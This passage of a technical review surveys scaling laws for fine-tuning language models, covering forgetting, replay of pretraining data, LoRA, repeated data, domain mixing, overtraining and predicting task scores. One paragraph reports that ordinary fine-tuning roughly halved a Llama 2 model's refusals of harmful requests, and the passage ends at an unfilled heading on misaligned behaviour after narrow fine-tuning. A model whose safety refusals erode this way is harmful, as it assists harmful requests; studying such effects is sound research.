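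1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 ≈ 267,000 / 430,000 ≈ 0.62

With 1% replay, the factor 1 + B·p is 6.44. Raised to the power 0.74 it becomes 3.97, which cuts the term to 0.16. The same calculation for the other values of p gives:

| Pretraining text in the mix | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.049 |
| 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.035 |
| 0.5% | 0.23 | 0.018 |
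| 1% | 0.16 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The printed exponents have only two digits, so the absolute values could be off by almost 20%. The ratios between them are much more certain.

The last term, E, is 0.05 or 0.06 in every domain. A nonzero value is surprising, because a very large model fine-tuned on very little data should forget almost nothing. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is very low by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning raises the rate again, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering it. They say this happens even when the fine-tuning data is all pretraining text.

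### Is 1% enough?

The paper's abstract says that 1% of pretraining data "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set", but the law implies only that it reduces forgetting. For the smallest model fine-tuned on arXiv, 1% replay removes three quarters of the middle term. With E (0.06) included, the total rise in loss falls from 0.68 to 0.22, so perplexity on pretraining text rises by 24% instead of 97%. Reducing the middle term tenfold would take about 4% replay.

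For the largest model, the total rise falls from 0.11 to 0.07, and most of what remains is E. "Prevents" is a fair description there, but this model had little forgetting to prevent.

The benefit also depends on the domain, and is largest where forgetting is worst. According to the fitted constants, 1% replay divides the middle term by 28 on mathematics but only by 2 on Wikipedia. With the smallest model and 30 million tokens, the term falls from 1.76 to 0.06 on mathematics, from 1.42 to 0.16 on the European Parliament text, and from 0.12 to 0.06 on Wikipedia. Across all twelve domains, the term with replay is between 0.05 and 0.17.

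Even so, replay needs little pretraining data and hardly changes the fine-tuning loss, although training takes more steps to reach the best checkpoint. In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 replayed tokens when it reached that checkpoint. The replayed text needs to be varied, however. When Bethune and colleagues limited it to as few as 32,000 tokens, long runs repeated it so often that the model overfitted to it and forgot more of the other pretraining data.

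### How far the forgetting law reaches

The average errors of 0.89% for fine-tuning loss and 0.49% for forgetting were measured on runs inside the grid. Bethune and colleagues repeatedly drew 125 points, with replacement, from the 125 runs in each domain and averaged the errors. These averages show how well the formula describes those runs, but not how well it predicts larger ones.

They also ran two held-out tests. In the harder one, they fitted the laws to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens. The average errors were 2.01% for the fine-tuning loss and 0.83% for the pretraining loss. In the easier test, which held out only the largest model and the largest dataset, the errors were 1.69% and 0.73%.

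These predictions of the total loss are good and could save a lot of compute. A 334-million-parameter run on 3 million tokens reached its best checkpoint in less than 2 GPU-hours, while a 1.27-billion-parameter run took up to 56.

The law's 0.83% error is less impressive when the goal is to predict forgetting, because most of the pretraining loss is L₀, which the researchers measure before fine-tuning. If the total loss is around 2.5, an error of 0.83% is about 0.02, nearly half of the 0.049 increase that the law gives for fine-tuning the largest model on 30 million arXiv tokens without replay.

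The harder test extrapolates by a factor of 3.8 in model size, while applying the law to a 400-billion-parameter model would extrapolate by a factor of about 300 from the largest model in the study. At that size, the law predicts that the middle term would shrink to about 0.0007 and nearly all of the rise would come from E, which depends on the learning rate, but nothing in the study tests this.

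The exponent for model size is also open to doubt because the larger models were fine-tuned at a lower learning rate. Bethune and colleagues set the rate to a thirtieth of the highest rate in pretraining, which gave about 0.000033 for the three smaller models and 0.00001 for the two larger ones. If a lower rate causes less forgetting, some of the apparent benefit of size comes from the learning rate. A large distortion is less likely, because in the harder held-out test a law fitted only to models with the higher rate still predicted the results for the two larger models fairly well.

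A second problem is that the larger models were also pretrained on more text, since each model was pretrained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models are easier to fine-tune, as are models pretrained on fewer tokens. A law that includes only model size, N, cannot separate the two effects, and many released models were pretrained on far more than 100 tokens per parameter.

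*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite effect of size. In its experiments, forgetting under standard LoRA got worse as models grew. Larger models also lost a greater share of their original performance, so they did not lose more only because they had more to lose.

Differences in when training stops may explain part of the disagreement. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* finds that doubling the model size cuts the number of steps to the best checkpoint by about 30%. If the same is true of text models, a large model that stops at its best checkpoint has trained for fewer steps and so has had less chance to forget. Training every model for the same number of steps would remove that advantage. No one has compared the two stopping rules on the same models, so it is too early to assume that forgetting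 disappears with scale.

### Forgetting under LoRA

LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning but doesn't eliminate it. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 256. The two datasets were OpenOrca, which contains instructions and answers, and a set of news articles published after the model's pretraining.

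Unlike Bethune and colleagues, he measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on encyclopedia text, treating the original model's predicted next token as the correct one. This detects changes that an ordinary test can miss. After training on OpenOrca, the model gave the same answer as the original on just 67.2% of a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy on them fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, because it gained some correct answers while losing others.

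Forgetting turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the fine-tuning loss:

forgetting = s − c·(fine-tuning loss)

The slope c was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for news, so lowering the fine-tuning loss by 0.1 increased forgetting by about 0.17 and 0.11, respectively. The fitted line explained 94.5% of the variance on OpenOrca and 97.4% on news.

The results for all the ranks fell near the same line. Using a lower rank or stopping earlier reduced forgetting only by reducing what the model learned. Kalajdzievski concludes that neither can prevent forgetting if the model has to reach a given fine-tuning loss. He also fitted a power law in the number of trained parameters and the number of steps, which raised the explained variance slightly, to 96.0% and 97.7%.

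These figures describe only the runs used to fit the line, which all used one model and lasted just 260 steps. When Kalajdzievski applied the line to very different parameter counts and to other fine-tuning methods, it tended to underestimate forgetting.

The model also forgot some of its safety training. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, while the rank-8 versions refused 24 after training on news and 16 after training on OpenOrca. Neither dataset was designed to remove refusals. The sample is small, and Kalajdzievski judged the answers by hand, but the halving of refusals after training on OpenOrca is a clear change.

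Kalajdzievski's conclusion applies to fine-tuning without replay. With replay, Bethune and colleagues reduced forgetting several-fold while the fine-tuning loss stayed nearly the same, so their result departs from the relationship he found between the two. Replay also works with LoRA. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* combines text resembling the pretraining data with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weak penalty, the model learned the new task as well as under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average. With a penalty ten times stronger, it forgot almost nothing but learned the task slightly less well.

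### Replay can improve the new task

Bethune and colleagues noticed that replay sometimes lowered the fine-tuning loss, particularly for small models, even though it uses some of the training steps for other text. Kotha and Liang (2026) studied this effect in a more controlled setting in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*.

The experiments used 150-million-parameter models, pretrained on web text and then fine-tuned on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data. Total training was fixed at 4 billion tokens, so any web text replayed during fine-tuning reduced the number of tokens used in pretraining. The models with replay therefore did not benefit from longer training.

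Kotha and Liang expressed the gain in terms of data by fitting a scaling law to runs of a reference method with different amounts of target data, then using it to estimate how much data that method would need to reach a given loss. With the best share of replay, 4 million tokens of instruction data gave the same loss as standard fine-tuning would with about 7.5 million, or 1.87 times as many. The multiple was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

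Replay helped most when the target data was new to the model. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code data into pretraining, replay during the second stage no longer helped. This suggests that replay eases an abrupt change from one kind of text to another.

The learning rate schedule had a larger effect. Even without replay, replacing the usual learning rate restart with one continuous schedule, in which the rate falls only at the very end, had the same effect as having 2.8 times as much target data for instructions, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 9.9 times as much for code. Most people who fine-tune a released model cannot avoid the restart, because developers usually release only the final checkpoint. Kotha and Liang ask developers to release an earlier checkpoint as well.

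Replay also helped Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, improving web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. The pretraining data for these models is not public, so Kotha and Liang replayed similar open datasets instead. At least on these tasks, then, replay does not require the exact text the model learned from.

### Laws for repeated data

The best-known law for training repeatedly on the same data comes from pretraining. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and replaced the data size in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount:

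D_eff = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. The fitted constant R* is about 15. With this value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the distinct data, almost as much as training on the same number of fresh tokens. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times the distinct data, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

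The early part of this curve matches the experiments well. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. But the formula cannot predict that repetition will raise the loss, as Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge, and it badly underestimated the loss of models that overfitted, such as some trained for 44 passes. The Google fine-tuning runs made as many as 100 passes.

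*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* adds the missing cost. Its simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The third term treats repeated tokens as new. The last term is an overfitting penalty that grows with the number of repetitions and with model size relative to the distinct data. The predicted loss can therefore fall and then rise, as it does in real runs. Raising weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty coefficient P by about 70%.

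Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes, but the new law implies that a larger model and fewer passes work better. In one test with 500 million distinct tokens and equal compute, the optimum under the older law was a 950-million-parameter model trained for 7 passes, while under the newer law it was a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for 3. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. The laws disagreed mostly because Muennighoff and colleagues had taken their basic Chinchilla fit from Hoffmann's runs. That fit explained only 71% of the variance in their own single-pass runs, and refitting it on their own runs raised this to 99%.

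Neither law applies directly to fine-tuning. The newer one covers models trained from scratch with at most about 20 parameters per distinct token. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens uses more than 2,000 parameters per distinct token, and the model starts with most of its knowledge. Kotha and Liang found that too many passes raised the loss in fine-tuning, an effect the older formula cannot describe.

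*Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* takes a simpler approach to fine-tuning and predicts only the lowest point of the curve. It fits the multiplicative law to the lowest loss reached by each of 35 combinations of model size and data. A fit to the 15 smallest combinations predicted the other 20 with an average error of 3.1%. The constants will not apply to text generation, because the models had at most 86 million parameters outside their embeddings and the loss measures how well they pick out the right passage rather than predict the next token.

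A second formula predicts when to stop. The number of steps to the lowest point grows roughly as U^0.92, where U is now the number of distinct query–passage pairs. Doubling the data requires almost twice as many steps, so the best number of passes hardly changes. Someone could therefore find a good number of passes on a small subset and use nearly the same number on the full dataset.

### Mixing several fine-tuning domains

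Replay is a mixture of two kinds of text, but general-purpose assistants learn from many at once. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* extends the data law to choose the proportions. For domain i, with D_i tokens of its own and D tokens in total, the loss is

L_i = C_i·(D_i + k_i·(D − D_i)^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i

The second part inside the brackets converts data from the other domains into an equivalent amount of data for this one. After fitting the constants, the method searches for the proportions that give the lowest total loss.

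For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the fitted values of β were 0.051 for general instructions, 0.043 for mathematics and 0.044 for code. These vary much less than those in Bethune's study, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.19, possibly because instruction datasets resemble each other more than raw mathematics problems resemble Wikipedia.

The fit is fragile. It estimates five constants from five runs per domain, and the amount of other data is the same in all five, so the runs cannot determine k and α separately. With the printed constants, and with sizes measured in tokens, 1.32 million tokens of mathematics and code are equivalent to only about 340 tokens of instruction data, so the term meant to capture the interaction between domains has almost no effect.

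Across four models and three data budgets, the perplexity of the chosen mixtures was nevertheless on average only 0.66% above that of the best of 21 mixtures found by trial and error. This may be weak evidence that the law can find the optimum, because the choice of mixture may not matter much here. For 5 million tokens, the printed constants give an optimum of about 41% instructions, 26% mathematics and 33% code. By the same constants, an equal three-way split would raise the average perplexity by only about 0.05%, and the worst of the 21 mixtures would raise it by about 1.3%.

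In one case, the method chose a mixture of 68% general instructions and only 32% medical data to train a model for medical questions. With the same total number of tokens, the model trained on this mixture had a perplexity of 5.42 and an accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 5.48 and 76.4% for medical data alone. The differences are small, but they agree with Kotha and Liang's finding that other text can help with the target task.

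The mixing law also has no term for repetition, so it counts every repeated token as new and cannot predict overfitting from repeated data. When the researchers reweighted the Tulu 3 instruction data, the method's proportions required more examples of precise instructions than the dataset contained, so they repeated the existing ones. The two Llama models then scored 6 and 14 points lower on a test of following such instructions than they did with the original proportions. The paper suggests overfitting as the cause.

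## Task scores after fine-tuning: where loss and scale stop predicting them

Most of the laws so far predict loss, but people fine-tune a model to get better translations or more correct answers. In the Google study by Zhang and colleagues, output quality usually rose as the loss fell, with one clear exception. In a second study, more pretraining lowered the loss on a translation task while the translations got worse. In a third, more pretraining improved a model but made its fine-tuned version worse.

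### A law for translation scores

Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on web text. The text was either in a single language (English, German, French or Romanian) or a mixture of English and one other language. The researchers saved checkpoints during pretraining, up to about 131 billion tokens, and fully fine-tuned them to translate from English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many of the output's one- to four-word sequences also occur in a reference translation.

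For a fixed fine-tuning dataset, they describe the score as a function of the number of pretraining tokens P:

score = (log(A·P^α))^β

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, log A + α·log P. If β were 1, each doubling of the pretraining data would add the same number of points. Writing P₀ for A^(−1/α) gives a form that is easier to read:

score = α^β·(log(P/P₀))^β

P₀ is the amount of pretraining at which the predicted score is zero, and the formula is meaningful only above it. For English–German translation with 6 million tokens of fine-tuning data, the fitted constants are log A = −180.75, α = 9.00 and β = 0.75, so P₀ is about 530 million tokens. The table shows the BLEU scores that the fitted laws predict for three fine-tuning datasets.

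| Pretraining tokens | 6 million fine-tuning tokens | 31 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 11.7 | 15.1 | 30.4 |
| 20 billion | 13.7 | 16.7 | 31.0 |
| 40 billion | 15.6 | 18.2 | 31.6 |
| 80 billion | 17.4 | 19.5 | 32.1 |

Rounding in the printed constants could shift the whole last column by about 9%, but it hardly affects the gain from the top row to the bottom row. Eight times as much pretraining adds nearly 6 points with the smallest fine-tuning dataset and less than 2 with the largest. With the largest fine-tuning datasets, pretrained models did little or no better than models trained on the translations from scratch.

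Isik and colleagues fitted the three constants to the four earliest checkpoints and held out the rest. As with the loss laws, the fitted curves are more reliable than the constants. Four points cannot determine three constants precisely, and the fitted values of α range from 0.00003 to 4 × 10^14.

### Lower loss, worse translations

The law worked when the pretraining text suited the task. Isik and colleagues measure the match with an alignment score. If s is the share of pretraining text in the source language and t the share in the target language, then

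alignment = s·t + 0.7·s + 0.8·t

An even mixture of English and French scores 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 1 for English–French translation. English alone scores 0.7, French alone 0.8, and German or Romanian alone 0.

The law failed on English–French translation with 42 or 210 million tokens of fine-tuning data. For models pretrained only on English, BLEU at first rose as the law predicts. Beyond a certain amount of pretraining, it fluctuated and sometimes fell, while the loss on the same task kept falling along a smooth power law. Models pretrained only on German or only on Romanian showed the same pattern, but models pretrained only on French did not.

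A developer who tracked only the loss would have kept adding English text. COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, showed the same fluctuations as BLEU, which rules out a quirk of BLEU but not an accident in these particular runs. The 770-million-parameter model also deviated from the law after English-only pretraining, which is stronger evidence against an accident.

The alignment score does not predict when the law will break. On English–German, the law held for models pretrained only on English, and even for those pretrained only on French or Romanian. Low BLEU scores were a better sign, since the three kinds of pretraining text that broke the law on English–French also gave the worst translations. Isik and colleagues suggest fine-tuning several checkpoints and treating the pretraining text as a poor match if the scores go up and down.

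The cause is unclear. BLEU penalizes translations that are too short, but the penalty never applied in these runs, so the wording itself must have got worse. One possible explanation is that loss and BLEU test the model under different conditions. To calculate the loss, researchers give the model the correct previous words at every step, but when it translates, it continues from its own words, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence. A model could therefore get better at predicting words on average and still write worse translations.

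### OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

Isik and colleagues used models with short pretraining by current standards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied much longer pretraining. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

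Before fine-tuning, the later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. Overall, the 3-trillion-token model performed like one pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call such a decline catastrophic overtraining.

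The effect depended on the task and the model. When the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept improving with more pretraining, while scores on some of the general benchmarks declined. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo models showed no decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach the same point at about 17 trillion tokens, but the study does not test this.

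Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in the OLMo-1B comparison. All the checkpoints come from one pretraining run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones have a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. To separate the two effects, they pretrained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, giving each run its own complete schedule in which the learning rate fell to zero.

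They then fine-tuned these models on six datasets and measured perplexity on both the new task and the original web text. At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning always raised web-text perplexity more in models that had been pretrained longer. Once this increase grew faster than the base model improved, further pretraining made web-text perplexity after fine-tuning worse. This happened earlier in pretraining at higher learning rates.

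Tuning the learning rate removed only some of the decline. For the 30-million-parameter model, very long pretraining still worsened performance on the fine-tuned task for two of the six datasets: RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and TREC, which asks for the type of a question. It also worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on mathematics, code, film reviews or RTE. Neither measure worsened for the remaining dataset, which contains questions about social situations.

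### Why longer pretraining makes a model more fragile

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the same change to the weights does more harm after longer pretraining. They tested this without fine-tuning by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens. With more pretraining, the perplexity measured after the noise was added first fell and then rose.

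They also derive this U-shape for a much simpler model, a linear network with two layers. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning a feature of size σ removes σ² from the loss, but it also gives the noise one more thing to spoil. For noise of size γ in d dimensions, the extra damage is about 2dγ²·σ, so the net change in the noisy network's loss is

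(2dγ² − σ)·σ

If 2dγ² is 0.1, learning features of size 1, 0.5 and 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.02. Learning the next feature, of size 0.08, raises it by 0.0016. From then on, the damage each new feature makes possible outweighs its benefit, so further pretraining hurts. With stronger noise, this happens earlier.

Fine-tuning changes the weights less randomly than adding noise does. For the linear network, Springer and colleagues prove that the decline is unavoidable if the new task is different enough and nothing limits how much the weights change. Penalizing large changes delays the decline, but the network then learns the new task less well.

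Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to the falling learning rate. Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward as the weights move away from a minimum. Near a minimum with curvature h, one step of gradient descent at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training cannot settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of any minimum with curvature above 2/η, and lowering the rate lets it settle in sharper ones.

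For two of the models they examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, the developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, both should have risen throughout pretraining.

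Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence shows only a correlation. It also doesn't fully explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, which all ended pretraining with a learning rate of zero but were still more fragile when trained on more tokens. Longer runs spend more steps at low learning rates, so the schedule may matter there too, but the number of tokens may also have its own effect.

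### How both can be true

In the joint law of Zhang and colleagues, more pretraining data always helps. A law that could describe overtraining would need a second term that grows with P, for example

L = A/P^a + C·P^b + E

This formula is an illustration, not a fitted law. Its minimum is at P = (aA/(bC))^(1/(a+b)). If a higher fine-tuning rate increases C, the minimum moves towards smaller P, as it did in the experiments. If C is small enough, the rising term is too small to detect over the range measured so far, and the simpler law fits well.

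This probably applies to the Google study, whose pretraining-data experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model and at most 283 billion tokens, about a ninth of the amount at which OLMo-1B began to decline. The studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues fitted the loss on the fine-tuning task, where the decline is uncommon, while Springer and colleagues saw it more often in general ability.

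The learning rate matters most. Springer and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to how the best fine-tuning rate changes as pretraining gets longer:

- If the best rate stays the same, both the new task and general ability eventually get worse.
- If it falls slowly, the new task can keep improving while general ability declines.
- If it falls quickly, the smaller updates offset the greater fragility and both keep improving.

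A law in which pretraining always helps can therefore hold for tasks a model can learn with small updates, but it is likely to fail when a task needs large updates and the model has had very long pretraining. The Google study used one learning rate for every checkpoint, which would put the most fragile checkpoints at a disadvantage and make pretraining data look less useful than it is.

Isik's falling BLEU scores probably have another cause. Her 3-billion-parameter model had been trained on at most about 44 tokens per parameter, and its loss on the translation task was still improving.

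### Replications and ways to avoid the decline

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with three learning rates and three runs per setting. Under ordinary fine-tuning, performance again declined in the later checkpoints. This confirms the original measurement, but it can't show how common the effect is because it uses the same model.

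They then made the change from pretraining to fine-tuning gradual. At each step, the model minimizes a weighted average of two losses:

(1 − w)·(pretraining loss) + w·(fine-tuning loss)

The weight w rises steadily from 0 to 1 early in training, after which only the fine-tuning loss remains. With this method, later checkpoints were as good as earlier ones or better. On the Tulu instruction data, the best result came from the final checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained. Replaying a constant share of pretraining text also reduced the decline. The number of pretraining tokens alone therefore doesn't determine how a model responds to fine-tuning.

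A lower learning rate also helps. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each at several rates and compared them at equal loss on the fine-tuning data. The models trained at lower rates kept more of their general ability. The comparison uses training loss, so it doesn't show which rate generalizes best on the new task. They advise using the lowest rate that doesn't hurt performance on that task.

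They also suggest that developers shorten or skip the final learning rate decay in pretraining. This agrees with Kotha and Liang, who found that fine-tuning needed far less data when it did not restart from a fully decayed rate.

*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives partial support from a different kind of test. The paper tested whether a fine-tuning run still reached essentially the same solution after tiny changes to the run. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable in this sense. It did not consistently help language models, and it made some billion-parameter ones less stable. The paper only speculates that overtraining is the reason.

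### Laws fitted directly to accuracy

Since loss can mislead, it is tempting to fit a law to the task score itself. Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose

accuracy = A·V^β·M^γ + E

M is model size, and V, the dataset volume, is the number of examples multiplied by their average length in tokens. E is the baseline from which accuracy rises, unlike the floor in a loss law, which is the value loss approaches as it falls.

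One study fine-tuned four models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters. Its main dataset, BRICC, contains 1,530 text segments labelled for gender bias. The study chose training subsets in three ways, with nearly the same total number of tokens in each.

| Subset | Examples | Average tokens per example | Total tokens | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few long examples | 171 | 67.6 | 11,558 | 27.8% |
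| Balanced | 347 | 33.3 | 11,545 | 29.4% |
| Many short examples | 455 | 25.4 | 11,570 | 29.4% |

Lagasse and colleagues conclude that the number and length of examples matter as well as the total number of tokens. The proposed law measures data only by that total, V, so with one set of constants it predicts almost the same accuracy for all three subsets. To account for the differences, they fit separate constants for each kind of subset, but they do not report the values. A law that captured the effect would need one exponent for the number of examples and another for their length.

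The effect is uncertain because 1.6 percentage points is small for a dataset of this size, and going from 347 to 455 examples made no difference. Short segments may also be easier to learn from because of what they contain.

The accuracies are strange too. About four fifths of the segments belong to the "biased" class, so a model that always answered "biased" would be right about 80% of the time. An accuracy of 29% means either that the models did far worse than that or that the score measures something stricter than described. In a second test, on MMLU, the models scored 33% to 34%, where guessing would give 25%. The total token counts printed for that test are identical to those for BRICC and are five to seven times the number of examples multiplied by their length.

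The fit also depends heavily on E, which Lagasse and colleagues chose by trying values from 0.20 to 0.30. If E is 0.20, the short examples raise accuracy above the baseline by 21% more than the long ones do. If E is 0.27, they raise it by three times as much as the long ones do. The study is useful for asking whether two datasets with equal token counts are equally valuable, but its formula does not yet predict accuracy reliably.

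### Why a bounded score needs a different curve

The formula can also predict impossible scores, because a power law with positive exponents has no upper limit and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If a model reaches 30% accuracy with 10,000 tokens of data, with E = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the law predicts more than 100% beyond about 83 million tokens, which is not unusually large for a fine-tuning dataset.

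The translation law of Isik and colleagues has no upper limit either, but logarithms grow so slowly that this doesn't matter in practice. With the constants for English–German and 6 million fine-tuning tokens, the predicted BLEU score would pass 100 only after about 10^31 pretraining tokens.

Studies of reinforcement learning often use an S-shaped curve instead. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) gives the share of problems solved after an amount of compute C as

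R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the upper limit, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is close to a rising power law, (R_max − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^b. When C is much larger, the remaining distance to the limit is close to a falling power law, (R_max − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^b. A power law can therefore describe the early part of the curve if it is fitted to accuracy, and the late part if it is fitted to the error rate. The full formula has the same form as the rectified law of Lin and colleagues, except that it rises instead of falling and uses compute in place of data.

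*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that S-shaped curves gave much more stable fits than power laws to the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of training, so they don't describe the start of a run.

A formula can include an upper limit even when the data cannot show where that limit is. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fits both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the scores of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Both fit the measured range well, although the S-shaped curve levels off and the line rises forever. The fitted ceiling of an accuracy law is open to the same doubt as the fitted floor of a loss law, and only runs close to the limit can resolve it.

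### Does validation loss pick the better model?

A developer can use validation loss (loss on held-out text) to compare fine-tuned models if the model with the lower loss is usually better, even if the loss doesn't predict exact scores. Most recent tests of this use pretrained models, and their results depend on which text is used to measure the loss.

The result most favourable to loss as a predictor of task scores comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026). The researchers plotted benchmark results against validation loss for several model sizes and ways of extending a limited dataset, and all the runs fell on a single curve. However, the models were too weak to answer some of the hardest benchmarks correctly, so for those the researchers measured the loss on the correct answer instead. That part of the result therefore compares one loss with another, while the rest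 uses accuracy on five tests of language understanding.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new pretrained model, describes a case where loss was a poor guide to benchmark scores. The developers used loss on held-out training text to choose a batch size, but a model trained with half that batch size scored slightly higher on benchmarks, 64.4% against 64.0%. Agreement between model rankings by loss and by benchmark score was only 42%. With validation sets closer to the benchmarks, agreement rose to 87% for web text, 93% for benchmark data and 94% for code. The figure for code is probably too optimistic for new models, because the developers had selected the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks.

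Loss can also rise while accuracy improves. On a multiple-choice question, the model only has to give the correct answer a higher probability than the others. Suppose the validation loss on the correct answer rises from 1.0 to 1.2, while the loss on the closest wrong answer rises from 1.1 to 1.6. The correct answer's loss is now lower than the wrong one's by 0.4 instead of 0.1, so the model is less likely to choose the wrong answer. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this pattern in ordinary language models that had begun to overfit in pretraining. If it also happens in fine-tuning, stopping at the lowest loss, as many of the studies behind these laws did, can end training before the score peaks.

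Loss before fine-tuning poorly predicts the result afterward, at least among models of equal size. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differ in pretraining data or objective. Perplexity was a misleading predictor of which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning. Other measurements from pretraining cut the rate of wrong predictions by more than half.

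Ranking fine-tuned models by their loss on the fine-tuning data would miss the differences in general ability that Rofin and colleagues found between models trained at different learning rates.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that average loss discards information. For example, two models tested on four tokens could both have an average loss of 1. One has a loss of 1 on every token, which means it gives each correct token a probability of about 37%. The other has a loss of 0 on three tokens and 4 on the last, which means it gives the correct token a probability of 100% three times and about 2% once. The two models may perform very differently on a task.

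The usual way to turn average loss into accuracy is a logistic law, an S-shaped curve with separate constants for each task. Hu and colleagues instead used a small neural network to predict accuracy for the rest of a training run from the probabilities of 256,000 individual tokens and the accuracies from the first 20% of the run. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic law, even though they gave the logistic law the true future loss. The network ranked competing models correctly 76.6% of the time, against about 64% for the logistic law.

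Most of the improvement seems to come from the early accuracies, not the token probabilities. On the ten main benchmarks, a version of the network given only those accuracies had an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the full network and 3.6 for the logistic law. Adding the average token probability to the accuracies made predictions worse on eight of the ten benchmarks.

All of these tests used pretraining checkpoints, so neither the error figures nor the trained network applies to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning runs are short, often repeat their data, and can damage one ability while improving another. The approach transfers more easily, because someone comparing fine-tuning runs can measure the task score at several early checkpoints and extrapolate, instead of relying on loss alone. Keeping the loss on each token takes almost no extra work, since the evaluation already computes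 it before taking the average. But a predictor would need a large collection of completed fine-tuning runs to learn how these measurements relate to final scores, like the one Luo and colleagues built for a single 7-billion-parameter model.

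## Misaligned behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, from 4 to 671 billion parameters

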